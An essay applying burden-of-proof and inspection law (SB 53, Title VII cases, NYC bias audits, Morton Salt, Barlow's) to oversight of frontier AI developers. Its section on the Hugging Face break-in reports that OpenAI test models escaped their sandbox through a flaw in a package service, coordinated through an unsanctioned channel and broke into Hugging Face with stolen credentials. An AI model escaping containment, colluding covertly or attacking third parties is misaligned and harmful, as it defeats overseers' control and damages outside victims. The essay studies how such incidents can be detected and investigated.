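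Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, could take the complaint further under SB 53. His office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. About a week later, Reuters reported that Bonta was building an AI oversight unit and had told OpenAI of the state's "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products (Hu and Dastin (2026), in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). By early December he had announced no decision on GPT-5.3-Codex. His office may have looked into the complaint and found nothing, or it may never have opened an investigation.

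### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in exposed a different limit of the law. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure how well they could hack. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was an internal service for fetching software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they reasoned might hold the answers to their test, using stolen credentials and other methods. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to the campaign group Not For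 Private Gain (2026).

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing only after that, and announced days later that its models were responsible. The first public evidence that OpenAI had lost control of its models therefore came from Hugging Face, the victim of the attack.

OpenAI did not have to report the break-in to the state because it fell outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. A spokesperson said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities anyway. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and those did not trigger the law either. Even a mandatory report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, not the public.

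Public reports were nevertheless enough for officials to act on. In a letter from the Iowa Department of Justice (2026) dated 3 August, the attorneys general of fifteen other states based their case against OpenAI on news coverage, Hugging Face's technical report and OpenAI's own announcement. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and warned that a court could punish it for losing them. They also asked it to stop such tests "unless and until" it showed it could run them responsibly. This request would put the burden of persuasion on OpenAI, though the attorneys general cannot impose that burden by letter.

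Later in August, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed up to the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new proposal could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, but that the protections might also be necessary. Monitoring would produce the logs that an investigator needs after a breakout, but they would be useful only if someone outside the company had a right to read them.

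California obtained more information through a formal investigation than through SB 53's incident reports. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI had recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state's account of this admission is accurate, the public had known about only a small fraction of the incidents. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026,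 *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*).

The cover of Bonta's complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Four advocacy groups had invoked the unfair competition law four days earlier, when they filed Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The groups quote the companies' own warnings about AI at length, much as Sacks had used Anthropic's warnings against it in June.

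### Whether "trust but verify" gives outsiders enough

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the reasoning behind SB 53. It argues that policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act before they understand a fast-moving technology, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor had commissioned.

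A second complaint from the Midas Project, in September, is the best evidence that publication can work. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and had committed in it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI told Forlini that the older framework remained its foundation, that the newer one explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements, and that it was confident in its compliance.

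This complaint is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it depends much less on internal records. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework. If the system cards contain no such summary for loss of control, the omission is evidence of a violation. OpenAI would then have to show that it published the assessment elsewhere or explain why it wasn't required to publish one.

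The comparison also shows why a developer might prefer a vague framework. OpenAI could defend itself in February because its sentence about safeguards was ambiguous, while its precise commitment to three tiers in four categories was easy for the Midas Project to challenge in September. It would be even harder to show that a company had broken a promise to take only "appropriate measures" for dangerous models. SB 53 limits this vagueness a little by requiring a framework to address thresholds, mitigations and other listed subjects, but a developer can address all of them in general terms. The Carnegie report treats the proper level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make.

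One remedy would be to read ambiguous safety frameworks against the developers that wrote them, as courts applying contract law often do with insurers and ambiguous policies. OpenAI would then have had to apply the safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex or clarify the wording before release, and companies would bear the risk of their own vague wording. The rule would not help with a framework that is clear but undemanding.

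Verification is the weaker half of the scheme. Outsiders can compare published documents with each other but cannot check whether they are true. The state learned of the 80 losses of control only after a victim came forward and an investigation began. Illinois goes further than California by requiring outside audits, which don't depend on someone complaining first.

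## Hiring discrimination and New York City's bias audits

Nothing obliged OpenAI to answer the Midas Project's complaint. A rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination knows about as little as the Midas Project did, because the employer holds the interview notes and the other applications, and knows the actual reason for the decision. But an applicant in the United States can sue, and since the early 1970s the Supreme Court has worked out in some detail what the applicant must show before the employer has to respond.

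### When the worker alleges a biased motive

Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in a layoff in 1964. He joined a protest that used parked cars to block the roads to the company's plant. The company advertised for mechanics the next year and rejected Green when he applied. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject people because of their race, but Green had no direct evidence of the managers' reasons.

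In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court divided a hiring discrimination dispute into three steps. The worker must first show that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied for an open job he was qualified for, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer must then state a legitimate reason for the rejection. McDonnell Douglas cited Green's part in a protest, and the Court accepted that as sufficient. Finally, the worker gets a chance to show that the stated reason is a pretext for discrimination. The Court suggested that Green look for white employees whom the company had kept or rehired after comparable misconduct.

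The initial showing only rules out the two most common innocent explanations, that the applicant was unqualified or that there was no vacancy. It includes nothing about motive, but it still creates a presumption of discrimination, and an employer that doesn't respond loses.

Lower courts disagreed about how strong the employer's reply had to be. A federal appeals court required a Texas state agency to prove that it had legitimate reasons for its treatment of an employee, Joyce Burdine, and that the people it hired or promoted were better qualified. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). It held that only the burden of production moves to the employer, which must offer evidence of a reason clear enough for the worker to challenge. The employer doesn't have to convince the judge that this was the real reason. The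 burden of persuasion stays with the worker throughout, as it did with the cargo owner in the suit over the sunken barge.

The Court thought this was fair to workers partly because they could obtain the employer's records. Anyone suing in federal court can use discovery, the pretrial stage when each side can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other. Burdine could also draw on the files of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates discrimination complaints. Without this access, workers would have almost no chance at the third step, because they would have to disprove the employer's explanation using only what the employer chose to reveal. An AI audit rule that copied the three steps but left out discovery would likewise let the developer answer a jailbreak report with a plausible explanation and withhold its logs.

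### When a neutral rule has unequal effects

An employer can also break the law without any bad motive. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for jobs outside its lowest-paid department. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas, hired before the diploma rule, were doing the same jobs well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a requirement with such unequal effects is unlawful unless the employer shows that it relates to the job. Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact.

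The Court made these claims much harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries. It held, by five votes to four, that workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the gap. The employer then had only to produce evidence of a business justification, and the workers had to persuade the court that the justification was inadequate.

Congress reversed the second point in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Once a worker proves that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must "demonstrate" that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, which under the Act means both producing evidence and persuading the court. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by proving that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. Workers must still identify a particular practice, but they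 may challenge a whole decision process if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. That exception could help people challenge machine-learning tools, which often combine many features of an application into one score.

These rules divide the work of proof according to what each side is likely to know. In a case about motive, the worker knows his own qualifications and the employer knows why it rejected him. In a case about impact, the worker needs the employer's figures on everyone who applied, so the rule depends on discovery and on federal record-keeping guidelines for employers. The employer knows what the job demands and why it chose the test, and since 1991 it loses if the evidence on whether the job justifies the test is evenly balanced. In the barge case, Justice Black wanted the party with superior knowledge to bear that burden. Congress agreed with him for hiring, but only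 after the worker has proved a gap in outcomes between groups.

Disparate impact is also a closer model for AI safety than the motive cases, because a model can be dangerous whatever its developer intended. But on 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on assessing adverse impact in AI hiring tools. Workers can still bring these claims themselves, because an executive order cannot repeal the 1991 Act, but they must do so without an agency to investigate on their behalf.

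### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used AI hiring tools from the software firm Workday. Every company rejected him, in at least one case within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the disparate-impact claim to proceed. She accepted that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

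A rejection within hours is a fair reason to suspect that software made the decision, but to prove disparate impact the plaintiffs need to know whom the tools scored, how, and which groups those people belonged to. They have spent much of the case trying to find out. In July 2025 Judge Lin ordered Workday to list the customers using its optional HiredScore features, as Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) reported. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs two more important sets of evidence.

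The first was Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but Beeler held that this did not waive the privilege. The second was the applicant data belonging to Workday's customers, which Workday had no legal right to obtain on demand. Meanwhile, some outside parties that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed were telling them to get the data from Workday. Beeler ordered Workday to produce its own federal workforce filings, because it uses the same tools to hire its staff. Judge Lin upheld the ruling in June.

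On 10 November, Workday asked Judge Lin to dissolve the group of 15,000 and to refuse a class action that could include millions of people. It argued that, for the overwhelming majority of the group, "there is no evidence" that the tools scored them at all, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday added that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data from discovery did not include it. Applicants cannot see whether software scored them, so these gaps exist partly because the plaintiffs could not obtain the evidence. Their lawyers may also be partly responsible. In January, one week before a deadline, they had asked for six more months, saying that Workday's production was late or incomplete. The Northern District of California criticised their approach in its order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026).

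Workday also compared 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature with nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups. This is weaker evidence than it looks because few applications lead to offers. According to the plaintiffs' figures, cited in BIN 1230, Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and employers extended more than 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. Almost any applicant would therefore report mostly rejections from both groups, even if the tools had halved their chances. A useful comparison would measure how often similar applicants succeeded with each group of employers.

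The plaintiffs could also lose on a point of law. Age discrimination falls under a separate statute. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January that this statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held. Judge Lin refused to dismiss the claim. She will hear the November motions on 9 March 2027.

Courts generally draw no adverse inference from a valid claim of privilege, so a company that tests for bias through its lawyers can learn that it has a problem without creating evidence others can use. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, written for the defence side by the law firm Houston Harbaugh, recommends the ruling as a guide and advises clients to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulators. Tests for regulators are much harder to protect. Gafni (2026), in *Why the May 29 Workday Ruling Should Change How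 HR Teams Pick*, notes that Workday claimed no privilege over a 2023 bias audit of one of its tools. An outside consultant carried out that audit because New York City required it.

### New York City's bias audits and the two presumptions

Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies in New York City from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023. The audit is required even if nobody suspects the tool of bias.

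An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. The law sets no maximum gap, so an employer may publish bad results and keep using the tool, although those results could support a disparate-impact suit. The city's rules require records of past hiring decisions, and allow test data only if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. Cen and Alur noted that the rules don't specify what the statistics are supposed to establish.

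A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps unless the data would be very surprising if it were true. Cen and Alur treat this as a legal presumption, so whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. They write *f* for the tool and *g*(*f*) for the amount by which it exceeds a permitted limit, so the tool complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. For a gap in selection rates, *g*(*f*) = |*r*₁ − *r*₂| − *η*, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates at which the tool selects two groups and *η* is the largest gap allowed. The auditor can then run either of two tests:

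| Presumption | Null hypothesis | Alternative | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | *H*₀: *g*(*f*) ≤ 0 | *H*₁: *g*(*f*) > 0 | The tool passes unless the evidence shows that the gap is too large |
| Non-compliance | *J*₀: *g*(*f*) > 0 | *J*₁: *g*(*f*) ≤ 0 | The tool fails unless the evidence shows that the gap is small enough |

Suppose the largest allowed gap is 5 percentage points. The auditor has records of 200 applicants from each group, and the tool selected 30% of one group and 27% of the other. The observed gap is 3 points, but with so few applicants it could easily differ from the tool's long-run gap. The typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.27 × 0.73/200), or about 4.5 points. To overturn, at the 5% level, a presumption that the long-run gap is on one side of the limit, the observed gap must be at least 1.645 standard errors,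 or 7.4 points, on the other side.

Overturning the presumption of compliance would therefore take an observed gap of more than 12.4 points, far above the 3 points observed. Overturning the presumption of non-compliance would take a gap below 5 − 7.4 = −2.4 points, so even identical selection rates would not have been enough. The tool therefore passes under the first presumption and fails under the second on the same 400 records. With about 2,750 applicants per group, the standard error falls to 1.2 points, and a 3-point gap is just small enough to overturn the presumption of non-compliance. An employer would be wise to collect more data than that, because if the tool's long-run gap is 3 points, about half of all samples of that size will show a larger gap and fail.

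The choice of presumption also determines who benefits from missing data. Suppose a tool's long-run selection rates are 30% and 20%, a gap twice as large as allowed. Under the presumption of compliance, an auditor would catch the violation about 98% of the time with data on 2,000 applicants per group, but only about 14% of the time with 50 per group. The employer therefore has no reason to hand over more records than it must, and Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify what period the records must cover. Under the presumption of non-compliance, an employer that hands over too little data fails the audit, so one with a fair tool has good reason to supply more.

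Cen and Alur find another problem with the words "statistically significant". A statistical test can reject its null hypothesis but never confirm it, so if the auditor presumes compliance, no quantity of records can properly establish compliance as a statistically significant result. A fair tool can therefore meet the literal wording of the rules only if the auditor starts by presuming it unfair.

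The example is so stark partly because the 5% level is a much stricter standard of proof than civil courts use. If every possible gap seemed equally plausible beforehand, then given the records of 200 applicants per group, there would be about a 63% probability that the true gap is within 5 points. The tool would therefore pass under a "more likely than not" standard, whichever side bore the burden. A city could presume non-compliance, which gives employers a reason to disclose, and accept weaker proof from small employers that will never have 2,750 applicants from each group.

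More data could also hurt an employer in court. With 2,750 applicants per group, a 3-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors from zero. Courts often take a gap of more than two or three standard errors seriously in discrimination cases, and disparate-impact law has no fixed 5-point allowance. A rejected applicant could therefore use the same records that the employer used to pass the audit to help make an initial showing in a lawsuit. For that reason, an employer might prefer to fail the audit or avoid having one.

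Hiring bias is relatively easy to measure statistically because every application adds a data point, whereas a catastrophic failure may be too rare to appear in any test. Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor who knows the mix of applicants needs more than black-box access under Local Law 144, since the law concerns the tool's outcomes and not how it reaches them.

### What enforcement has found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DiNapoli's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Nobody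 has proved that all 17 were violations, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

The department had most trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posts no audit is breaking the law or does not use such a tool. Local Law 144 requires audits even when no one suspects bias, but the department still has to suspect that an employer uses a tool.

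The department has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. A more direct remedy would be to require every large employer to declare whether it uses an automated hiring tool. Failing to answer would then be a violation that the department could detect without an inspection, though the department would still need the power to inspect employers that falsely answered no.

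## Government inspections and demands for records

When an agency demands records from a company that nobody has complained about, the company usually objects that the agency is on a fishing expedition. Employers would raise this objection if New York City's consumer department began checking who uses hiring software. The US Supreme Court gave its main answer to the objection in United States v. Morton Salt Co. (1950).

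### Demands for records

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had ordered Morton Salt, International Salt and eighteen other producers to stop certain pricing practices. The companies reported that they had complied. About four years later, in September 1947, the FTC told them to report again, with details of their prices and terms of sale since January 1944. Morton and International refused. The FTC had no evidence that either had resumed the banned practices. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled for the FTC, even though it wrote that the agency had "at most a suspicion", or perhaps just curiosity.

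Justice Jackson assumed for the sake of argument that the FTC was looking for violations without evidence of any. If it had asked a court to order the reports, he wrote, the court could have insisted on some evidence of a probable violation, because courts settle disputes that others bring to them. He considered an agency that enforces a law to be more like a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion or "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The agency's demand must still fall within its legal authority, be reasonably definite, and seek information relevant to the inquiry.

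The FTC had already found both companies in violation once, which makes its inquiry easier to defend, but the Court's reasoning also covers companies with clean records. In September 2025 the FTC used the same section of its statute, which doesn't require it to accuse a company first, to order seven companies with consumer chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, to report on how they test for harm to children.

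Tax investigators have a similar power. In 1963 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) summoned the president of the William Penn Laundry, a man named Powell, to produce records for 1958 and 1959. It had already examined those returns once, and the deadline for collecting more tax had passed unless there had been fraud. Powell asked why the IRS suspected fraud, and the agent wouldn't tell him. An appeals court sided with Powell, but the Supreme Court reversed it in *United States v. Powell* (1964). The IRS has to show four things:

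- the investigation has a legitimate purpose
- the records may be relevant to that purpose
- the IRS does not already have them
- it has followed the required administrative steps

None of these requirements concerns whether the taxpayer did anything wrong. The Court reasoned that if the IRS had to justify its suspicion first, it would have to litigate the very question it wanted to investigate. Once the IRS makes this modest initial showing, a taxpayer who resists on the ground of abuse must prove it, for example by showing that the agent wants to harass him or force him to settle another dispute. Three justices dissented and would have required the IRS to satisfy a judge that it was not acting capriciously in reopening years that the law treats as closed.

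Dynamo Holdings, a partnership under investigation for large interest deductions, twice extended the deadline for assessing its taxes but refused a third time. Soon afterwards, the IRS summoned four people associated with it. The four suspected retaliation and asked to question the agents. Justice Kagan (2014), writing for a unanimous Court in *United States v. Clarke*, held that a bare accusation doesn't entitle someone to question agents, but "specific facts or circumstances plausibly raising an inference of bad faith" do. Circumstantial evidence can be enough, since a taxpayer rarely has direct evidence of an agent's motives. The four had offered the timing of the summonses as evidence, but they still lost when the case went back to the lower courts. According to Justia's summary of *United States v. Clarke* (2016), the appeals court agreed that a summons issued solely to retaliate would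 be improper, but the district court found that the four had not met their burden and enforced the summonses.

The standard in *Clarke* would suit an outside AI auditor quite well. A reproducible jailbreak, or a system card that omits a promised assessment, is a specific fact from which an auditor can plausibly infer a problem. But no court has applied *Clarke* this way, and a private auditor has no summons power for a court to enforce.

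Access can take years even when the threshold for demanding records is low. The salt companies resisted for more than two years. The IRS summoned Dynamo's associates in the autumn of 2010, and an appeals court was still considering their objections in March 2016. In that time, an AI developer would have replaced the model under investigation many times. Whether the logs survived would depend on an early order to preserve them.

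### Entering the premises

Inspectors who want to enter a building face a stricter rule, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant had refused to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that they needed one, but held that a judge could issue it without evidence of a violation in that particular home. The inspectors had to show only that the inspection met reasonable general standards based on factors such as the time since the last inspection or the condition of the area.

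The same question arose for businesses in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In 1975, a federal safety inspector without a warrant tried to inspect Barlow's, an Idaho electrical and plumbing firm. No one had complained about the firm; it had come up in the agency's selection process. The Supreme Court held that the owner, Bill Barlow, was entitled to insist on a warrant. But the agency could have obtained one without suspecting him of anything, by showing that it had chosen his firm under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how employees are spread across industries and how often the agency wants to inspect each area.

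Justice Stevens, dissenting, objected to requiring a warrant that could be issued without probable cause. He pointed out that the Constitution forbids such warrants, and he would have allowed routine inspections with no warrant at all. The majority thought a warrant was still useful because a neutral official would confirm that the inspector was following a plan, and the owner would learn what the inspector could look at. The application in Barlow's case had mentioned an inspection programme but never described it or explained why his firm was in it. The Court also wanted particular care over the scope of document searches. The order against Barlow had covered all files and papers bearing on workplace safety.

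A few trades get less protection. In November 1982, five police officers visited Joseph Burger's Brooklyn junkyard and asked for his licence and his register of vehicles. He had neither, and when the officers checked serial numbers in the yard against a police computer, they found stolen cars. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld the warrantless search because vehicle dismantling was a "closely regulated" industry whose owners know that inspectors will come. Even in such an industry, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the scheme, and the statute must tell owners what to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion, as a warrant would.

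Los Angeles tried to go further by requiring hotels to keep guest registers and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could face six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down the demand provision by five votes to four, holding that an operator must have a chance to put an objection to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The majority did not think this would burden the police much, because officers can fill in a subpoena form without probable cause, most owners will comply, and an officer who reasonably fears tampering can guard the register until a hearing. For AI logs, a preservation order serves the same purpose as guarding the register.

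In *Patel*, the Court also counted only four closely regulated industries in its case law: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, partly because they are "not intrinsically dangerous". Little, in *Opinion analysis*, wrote that the decision appeared to narrow the exception. Lower courts have not treated the list as complete. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has added commercial fishing and family day care, according to FindLaw, and in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* it upheld warrantless searches of a massage business. By contrast, the Animal Legal & Historical Center describes a decision that revived a challenge to inspections of Kansas kennels, partly because kennels lacked a long tradition of regulation.

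It is unclear whether frontier AI developers count as closely regulated. One argument for including them is that the *Burger* opinion repeats an earlier warning that it would be absurd to exclude nuclear power just because its regulation is recent. The developers' own statements about catastrophic risk would also help a government show that the work is intrinsically dangerous. But the test also requires it to be obvious to owners that inspectors will visit periodically, and California's SB 53 sets up no programme of inspections. A legislature could avoid the argument by letting developers object before any penalty, which would be a small burden and would protect them from an official with a grudge.

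### The European test for surprise inspections

Under European competition law, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a surprise inspection of a company's offices without a warrant from an EU court, and can fine the company if it resists. But the Commission must already have sufficiently serious indications of an infringement, and the EU's judges can check afterwards whether it did. If they annul the order, the Commission cannot use what it found during the inspection.

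The judges have mostly used this power to narrow orders that went further than the evidence. In 2009 the Commission inspected the French cable maker Nexans. It had reasonable grounds to suspect collusion over high-voltage underwater and underground cables, but its order covered electric cables in general. In 2012 the EU's General Court annulled the part of the order that covered other cables. In 2018 it also partly annulled an order to inspect České dráhy, the Czech state railway. The Commission had enough evidence to suspect České dráhy of charging below cost between Prague and Ostrava, but not enough to investigate its other routes or other kinds of misconduct.

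EU courts eventually annulled in full the Commission's orders to inspect two French supermarket groups, Casino and Intermarché. The Commission inspected them in 2017 because it suspected them of exchanging information about supplier terms and, separately, about their future commercial strategies. The General Court found too little evidence for the second suspicion and annulled that part of the orders. In 2023 the EU's highest court annulled the rest because the Commission had based the orders on supplier interviews it had not properly recorded.

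An AI regulator could borrow two rules from these cases. First, evidence about one danger should not justify a search of records about another. A jailbreak that helps with hacking would justify a search for cyber misuse, but not a search of the developer's biology work. Second, officials who act on a tip should write it down. Outsiders still cannot assess the telephone tips about Claude Fable 5, though the Commerce Department was not conducting an inspection in that case.

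The European test applies to surprise inspections. The Commission can request information by letter without meeting it, and can open an inquiry into a whole sector when competition there seems to be failing, even if it suspects no particular company. Its powers over AI models come from a separate law, the AI Act.

### Placing AI evidence on the scale

These rules form a rough scale that ends with criminal probable cause, meaning a fair probability that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. The first two columns of the table below describe existing law. The third is an argument about where requests for AI evidence should fall on that scale, which no court has settled.

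| What officials must show | Existing example | Where AI evidence might fit |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires every company to file the record | Periodic reports of workplace injuries | Safety test results and incident reports |
| The demand is authorised, definite and relevant | *Morton Salt*, *Powell* | Internal documents, logs of the developer's own tests, staff interviews |
| A neutral plan selected the company | *Camara*, *Barlow's* | Routine visits, including supervised tests of the model |
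| Specific facts make wrongdoing plausible | *Clarke*, for questioning tax officials | Customers' conversations |
| There are sufficiently serious indications of an infringement | EU surprise competition inspections | Unannounced searches of offices and staff email |
| There is probable cause | Criminal search warrants | Seizing a copy of the weights |

In the first three rows, the government needs no suspicion of wrongdoing. Logs appear in two places because some record the company's own activity and others contain customers' private information. Records of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face during a test are the company's own business records, whereas a customer's conversations with a chatbot may include medical or legal secrets. US tax law makes a similar distinction. The Justice Department (1984) noted in a brief that a different provision applies when the IRS seeks information from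 a third party about taxpayers it cannot identify. The IRS must first show a judge a reasonable basis for believing that the person or group may have broken tax law.

Staff interviews fit easily within existing rules, since an IRS summons can already require testimony under oath if the agency makes the showing required by *Powell*. But employees can refuse to give evidence that incriminates them, a constitutional right that corporations lack, as the Supreme Court noted in *Morton Salt*. Interviewers should therefore expect some engineers to bring their own lawyers and decline to answer certain questions.

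Model weights fit least well within a demand for records. One of the salt companies warned that if the FTC won, it could require carmakers to file automobiles along with their reports. Justice Jackson replied that the limits on the FTC's power would stop it "considerably short" of that. A copy of the weights is more like the automobile than the report. But a statute could authorise officials to take a copy, and the ordinary test for a records demand doesn't become stricter just because the material is valuable.

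Officials should arguably need the strongest evidence to demand a model's weights, because a leak could not be undone and would harm people outside the dispute. But strong suspicion does not make an agency's computers more secure, so before officials take a copy, they should also have to show that they can keep it safe and that supervised tests on the developer's machines could not answer their question.

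### Fishing expeditions and neutral selection

The fishing objection is that officials might use inspections to punish companies they dislike, or might search so many records that they would eventually find a violation at any company. Requiring officials to suspect a violation before they inspect reduces both risks, but it would defeat the purpose of routine inspection, which is to find problems that nobody outside the company has noticed yet, like most of OpenAI's losses of control before California investigated.

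A neutral selection rule would prevent an agency from abusing its discretion over whom to inspect, without requiring it to suspect wrongdoing first. For example, the agency could visit every frontier developer once a year or after every major release. This would be easier in AI than in workplace safety, because there are few frontier developers and millions of workplaces. The agency could keep the visits somewhat unpredictable by drawing the dates at random.

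Even if an agency chooses companies by a neutral plan, its inspectors can still ask for every record. But the agency can choose records neutrally too. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of a developer's test sessions contains an unreported escape attempt. If inspectors drew 3,000 sessions at random, they would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt, and they could leave all the other sessions closed. If only one session in a million contained an attempt, the chance would fall to about 0.3%, and the inspectors would need a specific suspicion to know where to look.

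## Source code and chat logs in court

A federal agency can often demand records without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing, but a defendant who wants to inspect the software behind the prosecution's evidence usually has to give the judge a reason. The best reason is a flaw in the software, but the defendant may need to inspect the software to find one. American courts had to deal with this problem in drink-driving cases long before anyone asked for an AI company's logs.

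### Two drivers and one breath-testing machine

Minnesota police stopped Dale Underdahl in February 2006 and Timothy Brunner in July 2007 on suspicion of drink-driving. The Intoxilyzer 5000EN, a testing machine, measured their alcohol concentrations at 0.23 and 0.18, above the limit of 0.08. Under state law, the machine is presumed reliable, but drivers can challenge its reliability. Both men asked for its source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. The trial courts gave the state 30 days to produce the code, or they would exclude the test results and dismiss some of the charges.

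In *State of Minnesota vs. Dale Lee Underdahl* (2009), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the order in Brunner's case and reversed the one in Underdahl's. It required "some plausible showing" that the code would be material and favourable to the defence. Underdahl had filed a request with no evidence attached. He argued that attacking the testing method was his only way to dispute the result, but he gave no reason to expect that the code would help him. Brunner filed nine exhibits, including a computer scientist's testimony about the defects that source code can reveal in voting machines, and a report on defects in the code of a different breath-testing machine, used in New Jersey.

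None of Brunner's evidence identified a fault in the Intoxilyzer, but the court accepted evidence about comparable software as grounds for requesting the source code. An AI auditor could make the same argument. For example, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents after OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, and these incidents together would be a plausible reason to ask a fourth developer for its test logs.

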